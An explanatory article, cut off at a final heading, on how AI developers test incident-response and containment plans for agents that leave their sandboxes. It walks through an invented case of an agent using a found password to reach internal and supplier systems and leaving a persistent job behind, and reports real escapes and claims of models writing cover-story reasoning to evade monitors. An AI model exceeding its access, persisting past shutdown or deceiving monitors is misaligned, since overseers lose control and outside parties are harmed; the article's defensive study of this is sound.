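# How AI developers test their incident-response and containment plans

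## What the plans are and how they can be tested

An incident-response plan is a written procedure for detecting, escalating, stopping, recovering from and reporting an incident. AI developers keep these plans for when people misuse a model or when a model acts outside its instructions. Containment means keeping an AI system, and the effects of its actions, within the limits its operator has set. Developers contain an agent (an AI model together with the software that lets it run commands and use tools) mostly by restricting what it can access. They turn to the incident-response plan when those restrictions fail.

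The procedures come from cybersecurity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to computer security incidents, SP 800-61, and a workshop abstract from NIST (2026) gives its four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, carried a similar cycle over to advanced AI models. In one of their invented cases, journalists find that a political group has used a company's model to destabilise a small country. The company's security team escalates the story, the company cuts the number of requests that customers may send per hour, and it lifts the limit some months later. The danger there comes from users of a released model, and the remedy is to narrow their access. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response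 in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, starts from a different worry: agents that go wrong during training and evaluation, often before the model has any customers. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

### One incident from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to test how well a new model repairs broken software. It starts forty copies of an agent, each in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) with access to the faulty code and one server that supplies software packages. An engineer has left a password in a file on that server. One copy finds the password and uses it to log in to an internal storage server it was not given access to. This login happens at minute 0. The storage server's log records it, so a person could notice it from then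 on.

At minute 4, a monitor, an automated system that reads the agents' commands, raises an alert. The engineer on call has to work out whether the login is a fault in the test set-up, a permission that a colleague granted without recording it, or a breach. It takes her until minute 20 to read enough of the log to tell. She then escalates, handing the matter to someone with the authority to act. A rule for when to escalate would help her. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers' safety frameworks, their published policies on severe risks, had no consistent approach to escalation, and that there was no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

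A security lead and the manager of the research project must decide what to stop. Stopping one copy loses almost nothing, but stopping all forty throws away a day's work, and the alert may turn out to be a mistake. While they discuss it, at minute 40, the agent uses the same password to enter an outside supplier's systems. At minute 50 they agree to stop everything. John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, commented on another plan in Security Magazine. He asked for very clear lines on who may order a shutdown of network access, and on what protects that person politically afterwards. Both would have helped the security lead and the project manager in this case.

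Someone then ends the forty processes and cancels the password, which takes until minute 55. But the agent had also set up a small nightly job on the storage server that fetches new files, and ending the agent's processes doesn't remove it. Staff have to find and remove the job, and replace any other credentials the agent read.

Recovery means rebuilding the environment from a version the developer trusts, and restarting only after checking that the weakness has been fixed. One way to check is to replay the recorded incident against the strengthened controls and see whether they would have caught it, a test that National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* highlights from the agencies' guide. After an incident during training, a careless recovery could also reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make that behaviour harder to detect next time. Finally, the developer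 reports the incident to the supplier, to government where the law requires it, and to the public where appropriate.

### Control incidents and near-misses

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the task's scope or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The policies may be implicit, so the definition can apply even if nobody had told the agent to leave the storage server alone. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident an AI system is the source. An incident can be both, as in the invented case once the agent enters the supplier's systems. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause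 a control incident without breaking into anything.

A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The developer would have had a near-miss if the storage server had refused the password, or if the password had sat in that file for a month without any copy opening it. In the second case, nobody might ever have found out.

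The definition depends heavily on the word "significant", and the agencies leave severity scores to future work. They also count an agent's actions as instructed when an attacker has hijacked it by planting text in a web page it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. The chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, calls this a blind spot in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, including the July break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and says about half reached an outside party. His own tally of all cases is over 80. The objection has some force for a response plan, because the engineer at minute 4 cannot yet know whether the agent read a planted instruction, and she has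 to do the same things either way.

### What changes when the source is an AI agent

Much of the case would unfold the same way with a human intruder. CISA takes roughly that view of attackers who use AI agents. In an alert of 30 November 2026, reported in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the agency wrote that such tools add speed and scale but don't change attackers' techniques or targets. However, the alert concerns hostile outsiders. In a control incident, the source is already inside the developer's environment, using access the developer gave it.

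Speed is the most obvious difference. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes NIST's report on the workshop as saying that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete".

An agent can also look for a way round an obstacle. A conventional program that lacks permission to open a file returns an error and stops. An agent may instead try another account or tool, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. This matters as much during the response as in the original breach, because an agent may also find a way round an incomplete containment measure. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants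 said isolating a single machine may not contain an agent that works through many tools and connected services. They added that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce.

Running more copies of a model raises the chance that at least one gets out of its sandbox. If, for example, each copy has a 2% chance of getting out during a run and the copies are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* copies gets out is 1 − (1 − 0.02)^*n*, or about 55% for forty copies. Real copies are not independent, because they share a model and tend to succeed and fail at the same things. This lowers the figure, but it also means that a weakness one copy has found is probably open to the other thirty-nine. If the copies can exchange messages, the others don't need to find it themselves.

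All this bears on a condition that any plan of this kind has to satisfy if it is to prevent a given harm:

**detection time + assessment time + decision time + stopping time < time to harm**

Both sides are measured from the first signal that the developer could have acted on. The left side adds up to the response time, with escalation counted as part of the decision, and the right side is the warning time. In the invented case, the response time is 4 + 16 + 30 + 5 = 55 minutes, and the warning time, up to the entry into the supplier's systems, is 40 minutes. A perfect monitor would have cut the response time to 51 minutes, which would still have been too late to prevent the break-in. Cutting the decision from 30 minutes to 14 would have reduced the response time to 39 minutes, which would have been just enough.

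Practitioners who defend against attackers' agents describe the same bottleneck. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. MeriTalk quotes John Harmon of Elastic on his company's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Both men work for security companies and neither was talking about a developer's own agents, so their figures give only a rough sense of scale. On that scale, though, faster detection does little for an organisation that needs an hour to decide what to do.

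A developer can remove the human decision from the response by letting the monitor stop the run automatically. However, false alarms then destroy real work, and the response depends entirely on the monitor. Milder measures reduce these drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues list several options short of full shutdown for released models, such as limiting how often a user may call the model or which features it offers. A developer could similarly freeze an agent's network access while the engineer reads the log.

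The inequality also has to be applied to a specific harm, since a response that comes too late for the supplier may still be in time to protect the supplier's customers. The stopping time runs until everything has stopped, so five minutes was an underestimate because a nightly job was still on the storage server.

### Exercises, and what they test

Emergency planners classify exercises by how much of the response participants actually carry out. US planners commonly use the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), which separates discussion-based exercises from operations-based ones.

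A tabletop exercise is discussion-based, so nobody touches a live system. For example, a facilitator might tell the security lead and the research manager that an agent has logged in to the storage server, and ask what they would do. With little effort, the two may discover that each thought the other had the authority to stop the run.

A drill tests one function live and in isolation, and the organisers compare the result with a set standard. For example, the developer might page the on-call engineer at three in the morning and time her reply, or shut down forty running copies of a model.

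A full-scale exercise runs the whole response live, from detection to recovery, under conditions meant to mirror a real incident. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes it as typically the most complex and resource-intensive kind of exercise, with people and equipment moving as if the emergency had happened. In a functional exercise, the intermediate form, staff work in real time but usually only simulate the movement of people and equipment. For an AI developer, a full-scale exercise would need an agent, or a convincing stand-in, to cross a real boundary in a set-up close to the one in daily use.

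*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) reserves "test" for systems and their components, which an organisation checks against a measurable standard, and "exercise" for people and plans. Its examples of tests are timing a chain of emergency phone calls and cutting the power to a system.

Timing the phone calls shows whether staff can carry out the plan, while removing the power can show whether one of the plan's assumptions is true, such as that a backup will start. This difference matters more for AI developers than either classification. An assumption here is something that must be true for the plan to work but that the plan itself does not bring about. If an assumption is false, the plan can fail even when staff carry it out perfectly.

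Established exercise doctrine tends to focus on whether plans can be carried out. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* lists determining "if plans can be executed as designed" as one outcome of a drill. Organisers discuss "assumptions and artificialities" at the first planning meeting, along with the date and location. They have to agree on some assumptions for the exercise to start, but the exercise cannot then test those assumptions. For example, if the facilitator begins by announcing that the monitor has raised an alert, the exercise does not test whether the monitor would have raised one. Larger exercises follow a prepared list of events, which controllers typically use to keep participants' activity within set bounds. If an agent exists only as entries on that list, it remains stopped once the staff say they have stopped it, unless the organisers have scripted a worse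 outcome.

Testing an assumption takes a different design, but the test can be small. The developer can ask skilled people to try to break out of the sandbox. It can slip a harmless but forbidden login into ordinary traffic, without telling whoever runs the monitor, and see whether an alert comes. It can stop forty copies of a model and then search every machine for any still running. Each of these drills could take a morning, while an expensive full-scale exercise might test none of the assumptions. FEMA says that tabletops can be used to "validate plans and procedures", which is true in a narrow sense, since a discussion will reveal a procedure that depends on an employee who has left, though not a stop command that misses one copy in forty.

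The same division applies to the inequality. Drills can measure most of the left-hand side, though a drill that begins by paging the engineer starts at minute 4 and misses the time to detect. Staff drills can't measure the right-hand side, which depends on the agent and what it can reach.

These plans depend mainly on four assumptions. The first is that a warning will appear early enough for people to finish responding. The second is that shutdown works, meaning that it ends the system's activity everywhere it runs, revokes its access, and removes its copies and anything else it has left behind. Developers who rehearse also assume that staff who did well in a scenario they knew was invented will do about as well in a real incident. The fourth assumption is that failures are visible. If the monitor in the invented case had never covered logins to the storage server, there would have been no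 alert at minute 4, and the run would have finished on schedule with good scores. A tabletop exercise on the same scenario the following week, opening with an alert from that monitor, would also have gone well without revealing the gap.

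## What developers' published plans promise and assume

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all publish safety frameworks, but none has published a full incident-response plan. A safety framework takes effect when a test shows that a model has reached a dangerous capability, and a response plan when an incident has occurred.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that the frameworks lean towards capability tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks and identified nine recurring elements. These include capability thresholds, protection of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and conditions for halting development, but not incident response.

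The halting conditions restrict when a model can be developed or deployed, but they do not amount to authority to stop an incident. Meta wrote that if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the risk cannot be mitigated, "we will stop development". OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and to have safeguards in place even during development once a model reaches "Critical". When the alert reaches the engineer in the invented case, the model may be below every threshold, or it may have crossed one and received the safeguards that the framework requires. In either case, the framework gives no guidance on whether she should stop the forty running agents.

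Many of these conditions are loose even as rules for halting a project. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the same number of frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, found developers promising that they "may consider" a pause or would pause "as appropriate". The frameworks also often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. A manager who wanted to keep a run going could comply with such wording without stopping anything.

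### OpenAI's summary of its response plan

OpenAI has published the most about its incident-response procedure. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, briefly summarizes an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan that the company has not published.

The process begins with detection, which OpenAI says can come through automated monitoring, employees, user feedback, notification from regulators or the press, or reviews of activity on and off its platform. The plan then "dictates procedures" for deciding whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams investigate the root cause, scope and impact, and "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents". Longer-term fixes follow, with a retrospective "if needed", and OpenAI checks whether it has to report the incident.

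This is a recognisable version of the cycle that NIST uses for computer security. The details that would help the engineer at minute 4 are all in the unpublished part. In the summary, OpenAI gives no severity levels or time limits and doesn't say who may order a stop. The framework's chapter on responsibility wouldn't help anyone decide what to do with forty agents, because it allocates only legal responsibility. One OpenAI company answers for compliance in California, and another, in Ireland, answers for compliance in the EU.

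The summary also puts investigation before containment, the order that let the agent in the invented case reach the supplier. OpenAI's full plan may well allow staff to freeze an agent's network access first, since a two-page summary would naturally compress such details, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

Listing the press as a way to detect incidents is unusual but candid. Press reports can work for detecting slow misuse of a released model, as in O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case, but if the press is the first to notice that an agent has left its sandbox, the developer has already run out of warning time.

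OpenAI relies on monitoring, but its framework also describes future models that could evade it. The framework sorts loss-of-control risk into three tiers, which OpenAI calls exploratory. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). At the third, monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. Monitoring is the first channel on OpenAI's list, yet the published summary describes a single process for all incidents, with no separate procedure for cases where monitoring may be unreliable.

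A more specific trigger for pausing work appears outside the frameworks, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The August post says that teams paged about a likely breach of a critical security boundary are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Teams therefore have to justify continuing, whereas most framework language requires them to justify stopping. The same post announced a revision of OpenAI's main framework. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a spokesperson told Axios in November that OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

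### The other four developers

In its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dealt with misaligned models (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) mainly by promising to write an "affirmative case" once AI could fully automate the work of junior AI researchers. The case would identify the most immediate risks from such models and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels, with monitoring as one of the measures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI and grades AI companies, quotes this passage in a survey of what each developer has published about controlling its models. An affirmative case gives reasons to believe that a serious incident is unlikely, but staff would still need a plan to follow if the reasoning turned out to be wrong.

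Google DeepMind is the most explicit about what it expects from a monitor. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework proposes to detect when a model might develop enough "instrumental reasoning" (the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal) to undermine human control. The company believes that from then on, an automated monitor that reads the model's explicit reasoning "is an effective mitigation". Once models can reason effectively in ways that nobody can monitor, further measures, which are still being researched, "may be warranted".

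This approach requires Google DeepMind to notice when a model acquires the ability and when the model's written reasoning stops being a reliable guide. The second is harder to notice because a misleading chain of thought looks like an ordinary one. Freedom Bunker relays a claim by unnamed insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI that their most advanced internal models have already hidden their reasoning or written "cover story" chains of thought. The claim is anonymous, second-hand and about other companies' models, so it can't show that the written reasoning of Google DeepMind's models has become unreliable, but it describes the failure that the framework leaves to future research.

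The edition of Meta's framework that METR compared covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, but not the risk of a model acting on its own. Its promise to stop development applies to a project, which leaves open what happens to copies of the model that are already running. By July 2026, Meta had loss-of-control provisions for the reviewers of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to assess, and the company had risen from sixth place to fourth.

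xAI, which fell from fourth to seventh in the same index, had one of the more concrete passages on emergencies. Its Risk Management Framework of 2025 lists steps the company would take on learning of an imminent threat, including loss of control: contact the authorities, revoke the access of the accounts involved, and, if letting a system run would materially raise the likelihood of a catastrophe, temporarily shut it down altogether. A review afterwards completes the list. The steps are sensible, but the framework introduces its thresholds and procedures as ones that xAI "may utilize", and revoking a user's account does nothing about an agent that no user is directing.

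The table below compares these texts with the assumptions behind a response plan. An entry is "stated" if the developer states the assumption explicitly, "implied" if the developer's procedure would work only if the assumption were true, and "absent" if the developer does not address it in the published text. The entries for OpenAI come mainly from the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and those for the other four developers come from the frameworks in force in late 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its framework.

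| Developer | Warning time | Shutdown | Monitoring | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Implied: staff investigate, then contain, with no time limit | Implied: response teams can "contain" an incident | Stated: automated monitoring is a detection channel | Implied: staff escalate "as appropriate"; no named decider |
| Anthropic | Implied: tests reveal a capability before it causes harm | Implied: the company can restrict access to a model in an emergency | Stated: monitoring may support the affirmative case | Implied: procedures exist for escalation and for release decisions |
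| Google DeepMind | Stated, for capabilities: detect the ability to undermine control as it develops | Absent | Stated: a monitor of explicit reasoning is effective, up to a point | Absent for incidents |
| Meta | Implied: the company recognises a critical risk in time to stop development | Absent: the promise concerns development, not running copies | Absent for a model acting on its own | Implied: a process exists for release decisions, with little on escalation |
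| xAI | Implied: the company learns of a threat while it is still imminent | Stated: temporary full shutdown in extreme cases | Implied: the company can identify the system and accounts involved | Stated in part: named roles own particular risks |

Developers state their assumptions about monitoring more readily than any others, perhaps because a monitor is also a safeguard they can point to. They almost always leave their assumptions about warning time implicit. When they do mention warning time, they mean the weeks or months between a worrying test result and a model's release, not the forty minutes between a suspicious login and a break-in. A developer could have plenty of time to act before a release and still have almost no warning of a break-in.

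Even the entries marked "stated" deserve some caution. When xAI writes that it would shut a system down, it assumes the shutdown would reach every copy and everything the system had started elsewhere. xAI's framework contains no test of this assumption.

### Promises to hold drills

Two developers once publicly promised to rehearse for emergencies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) provided for safety drills and recommended holding them at least once a year. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises OpenAI's leadership on severe risks, was to call for them. The drills were meant to give staff sensible default responses for emergencies that might move fast, including when there was commercial pressure to carry on.

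People hesitate to stop because of what they would lose. A drill that made someone give up a real day's work would test whether the company can bear that loss, while a discussion around a table would only test whether people say they would bear it.

OpenAI seems to have removed the passage on drills from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* does not promise drills either. In the newer framework, OpenAI commits to red-teaming (having skilled people attack its systems) and penetration tests, which can reveal whether a sandbox or a password store holds up. These exercises test the barriers but need not involve the staff who would have to respond if a barrier failed. OpenAI also promises to assess the framework every twelve months, but this is a review of the document and does not require anyone to practice stopping a process.

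In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised to develop internal procedures for incident scenarios and to run exercises to make sure it was ready for them. The policy gave three examples: pausing training because a model had reached a capability threshold, responding to a security incident involving model weights, and responding to a severe jailbreak (a technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) or another vulnerability in a released model. The list was open-ended, but none of the three starts with an agent doing something nobody told it to do, so a company could have rehearsed them all without practising for a control incident.

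Version 2.2 of the policy, from 2025, kept the commitment to exercises. It is unclear whether the commitment survived the later rewrite.

Neither promise specified what kind of exercise would count, what staff would have to achieve or whether anyone outside would see the results. A tabletop exercise that opened with an alert from a working monitor would have satisfied both. The loss of a written promise may therefore matter less than it seems, since a developer can run drills without promising to and could have kept the old promises with little effort. The main loss is that a journalist or board member can no longer point to OpenAI's promise of yearly drills and ask for the date of the last one.

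Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has made the most detailed public claim about a live exercise. It told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had held at least one full live emergency-response drill or simulation in the previous twelve months. It also reported having a documented response plan with a trigger threshold, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster, and said it could return a released model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours.

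These are the right things to ask about, and a named commander would have settled the argument between the security lead and the research manager. But the answers are Z.ai's own, and the company has published no plan to check them against. The 12-hour figure is also easy to misread, because it refers to replacing a released model with an older one for customers. That helps if the new version turns out to give dangerous answers, but it would not affect an agent inside the developer's own network, and the agent in the invented case needed 40 minutes.

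### Two outside scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) grades the companies' texts. One criterion is whether a company has "defined escalation procedures in case of incidents". Anthropic and xAI scored 75% on it, OpenAI 50%, Meta 10% and Google DeepMind 0%. The companies ranked differently on the next criterion, which covers protocols for deciding whether to go ahead with a model: Anthropic and Meta scored 75%, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 50%, and xAI 10%.

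xAI and Meta, in other words, were close to mirror images of each other. xAI described how a problem would travel upwards and had little on how the company decides whether to proceed, while Meta had the reverse. A response needs both. In Somani and colleagues' finding that developers had no consistent approach to escalation, this is roughly what the inconsistency looks like company by company.

The institute judged developers more harshly in its separate survey of control plans. It found no public plan from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or xAI for controlling a model that works against its developer, and only what it called an "early sketch" without technical details from Google DeepMind. It did record four illustrative safeguards in OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*: a second AI that supervises an agent's actions, human approval for some of those actions, reasoning that people can read, and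 logs that nobody can edit. All four help with detection or prevention, but apart from the option of withholding approval, they don't cover what staff do once the supervising AI objects.

In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safety practices for advanced AI, published an assessment of containment plans aimed at this gap. Inc. Russia reports that Guidelight defines a containment plan as a protocol, prepared in advance, that takes effect when a developer detects a model trying to get round human control. It sets out which access rights staff withdraw, who may keep working with the model and on what conditions, and when to take the system fully offline.

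Guidelight rated Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI on six priority practices from its own standard, using only public material. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch article, these practices included logging and monitoring what models do inside the company, suspending work after a rise in flagged behaviour, getting independent checks and publishing the results. OpenAI scored highest, with three out of five, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest.

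OpenAI earned its three without a formal public plan. Guidelight credited it for repeatedly suspending work, including internal training, after security incidents and for describing what had to happen before work restarted. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, linked the better rating to what the company disclosed after its models broke into Hugging Face.

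A method that rewards a developer for how it behaved after a serious failure is uncomfortable, because a company that has had no such incident, or has disclosed none, has fewer chances to show that it will stop. But past behavior is better evidence than a promise. OpenAI halted valuable work, which is some evidence that people there will decide to stop, though it doesn't show whether they would do so within minutes.

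Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index and led five of its six domains, but Guidelight ranked it joint last a few weeks later. The results are compatible because the index covers transparency, research and governance in general, while Guidelight looked for one specific kind of protocol. A good overall safety grade is therefore poor evidence that a developer has a containment plan.

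### Whether unpublished plans exist

The developers mainly reply that the scorecards measure what companies publish. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company has a process for restricting permissions, pausing workloads, limiting deployment or taking a model offline, and has used this process. A Google spokesperson said that Guidelight's report did not reflect the full range of its safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether the company has an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it has one and pointed to its existing system for assessing risk.

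Guidelight accepts that a company without public documents may still have internal measures. OpenAI's reply is the strongest of the three because the company's known pauses support it. The other two replies do not help resolve the matter.

Companies have legal and security reasons for keeping such plans private. Lily Li, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI, told TechCrunch that someone may sue a developer for misleading advertising if it makes very specific public commitments and then fails to meet them. Publishing an alert threshold would also help an attacker, or an AI agent that can read the web, stay below it.

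These reasons justify only some of what the developers withhold. An attacker gains nothing from learning that the head of security may stop any run without asking permission, when the last drill took place, or that staff searched for surviving copies afterwards and found two. A developer could keep its detection rules secret and still publish enough for outsiders to judge whether someone is responsible for the plan and whether anyone has tried it.

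Secrecy also has a drawback inside the company. If only a security team can read the plan, the research manager who has to agree to stop her own run may never have seen it.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. OpenAI published the summary of its response plan because of this requirement. The law leaves the content largely to developers, but they must comply with what they write. This reinforces the worry that Li described, because a company that promised to stop any suspicious run within ten minutes would be legally bound to do it, which makes vague wording safer.

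The rules for reporting incidents are firmer. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and covers four kinds of event. The first two are loss of control over a model and unauthorised access to, or theft of, model weights, each of which counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

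Nobody was injured in the hypothetical case, so California would probably not require a report unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's rules come in two layers. The AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how a company can show that it complies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, though the Act itself still applies to it. The code's deadlines for a first report depend on the harm:

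| Harm to which the model contributed | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under this scheme, the entry into the supplier's systems could well be reportable within five days, because a cyberattack can count even if no one is injured. Authorities in Brussels might therefore learn of the event when those in Sacramento do not. Near-misses mostly fall outside all of these duties, so governments will hear little about times when a plan's assumptions nearly failed.

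None of these reporting deadlines affects the response. Even the shortest is measured in hours or days, and in the invented case the supplier had already been harmed by minute 55. Reporting helps other developers and the authorities afterwards, but only if the company has noticed the incident. A developer whose monitor never covered the storage server would not know there was anything to report, and would not be breaking any deadline.

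Developers must describe how they would respond to an incident, but none of the three regimes explicitly requires them to exercise the response plan. The European code comes closest because it expects companies to test their security measures, for instance by red-teaming them. A company that did this thoroughly would learn a good deal about its sandboxes, but it could satisfy the code and both state laws without ever timing a shutdown or paging the on-call engineer. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require mechanisms for emergency shutdown.

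## Four views on whether the plans can be relied on

Because the law lets developers decide how to test their response plans, outsiders have had to judge the plans mostly by events in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real computer systems during security tests. Developers, security practitioners, people who plan for a loss of control, and critics of self-assessment have drawn different conclusions from these events.

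### The developers' case

Developers argue that they can learn from an incident which safeguard was missing and then add it. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI sets out a plan that would shorten every part of the response time.

The company wants to detect trouble sooner by extending its chain-of-thought monitoring, which previously concentrated on internal coding, to every workload in which the model has tools. It is writing severity levels to speed up assessment, with set triggers such as an attempt to get round a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents in separate runs. It also promises to settle who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify an affected party or approve a restart, which the security lead and the research manager had to argue about in the invented case. It is building one tool that halts all evaluations of a given type at once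 and another that ends an evaluation if the staff it pages don't answer.

OpenAI adds that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. With that much warning, even a slow response would have been in time. A faster incident would be harder to stop, because OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing and then allows another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both periods run out, an hour passes before anyone intervenes, which is longer than the 40 minutes the agent in the invented case needed. The report also lists the severity triggers and the halting tool under "Changes made", although OpenAI was still developing both.

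Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a classifier (an automated filter) that blocks an escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to let the model try to break out of the sandbox before an evaluation starts, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, which directly tests the plan's assumption that the sandbox will contain the model.

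Both companies paused valuable work to make these changes. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, and OpenAI still had a significant number of workloads on hold in August, pending a stricter security standard that they had to meet.

Developers find it easiest to fix the weakness that has just caused an incident. Anthropic had already run a large security programme that spring, moving roughly 150 product engineers from their usual work to security, reliability and privacy. By its own account, the programme overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where the July incidents happened. More monitoring would still require human judgement. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives.

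### The security practitioners' case

Many security practitioners think the developers have mistaken an old problem for a new one. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, says in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) that his team had similar breakouts in 2019. In one, his co-founder was running a prototype at home when the agent found a sound card's administration page, looked up the default password online and logged in. A misconfigured firewall then let it out to scan other systems.

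Others have said much the same about the summer's incidents. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Aviv Nahum of Above Security calls them "preventable security mistakes". In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes "a sandbox with a hole" and a system that apparently nobody was monitoring. According to *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), a post on a personal blog, half a dozen security professionals interviewed by CSO Online in October also blamed a failure to take basic precautions.

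They propose treating an agent like an employee who might turn against the organisation. They would give it only the access its task requires, log everything it does, and design the system on the assumption that somebody will make a mistake. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told TechTarget that "guardrails are etiquette, and access control is law". A model's training may make it unlikely to use a password it finds, but a password that gives no access is harmless even if the model uses it. In the invented case, the incident depended on a single password in a file.

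Anthropic's incidents fit this account well, because a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left an internet connection open. OpenAI's fit it less well. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* points out that OpenAI's model exploited an unknown vulnerability, which is a different class of failure from a configuration error. A practitioner could reply that one unknown flaw should never be enough to breach containment, and that many of OpenAI's workloads shared a single credential for the same package server. But OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads in early July, after an earlier compromise, and within days agents reached the internet again through a separate flaw.

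Some practitioners therefore want stricter measures. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports experts' view that the most capable models may need air-gapped testing, with no outside network connection. In SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026), Ben Hanson of the security company Zenity says, "We don't know how to govern agency." He doubts that restricting access is enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on context, intent and trust.

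Most of these people work for firms that sell security products or advice, so they have a commercial interest in the diagnosis, but the argument doesn't depend on them. In *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026), a scholar of technology law and ethics writes that software with a fixed goal will pursue every option its makers haven't ruled out, and that computer scientists have known this for decades.

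A harder problem with the claim that established practice works when applied is that it is difficult to disprove, because after any break-in somebody can find a control that the developer failed to apply. Only a test run beforehand can settle whether the claim is true. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* proposes testing by blocking the agent's task, making a tool fail or feeding the agent misleading content, and then verifying that the surrounding system stops any forbidden action the agent tries.

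### Planning for failed containment

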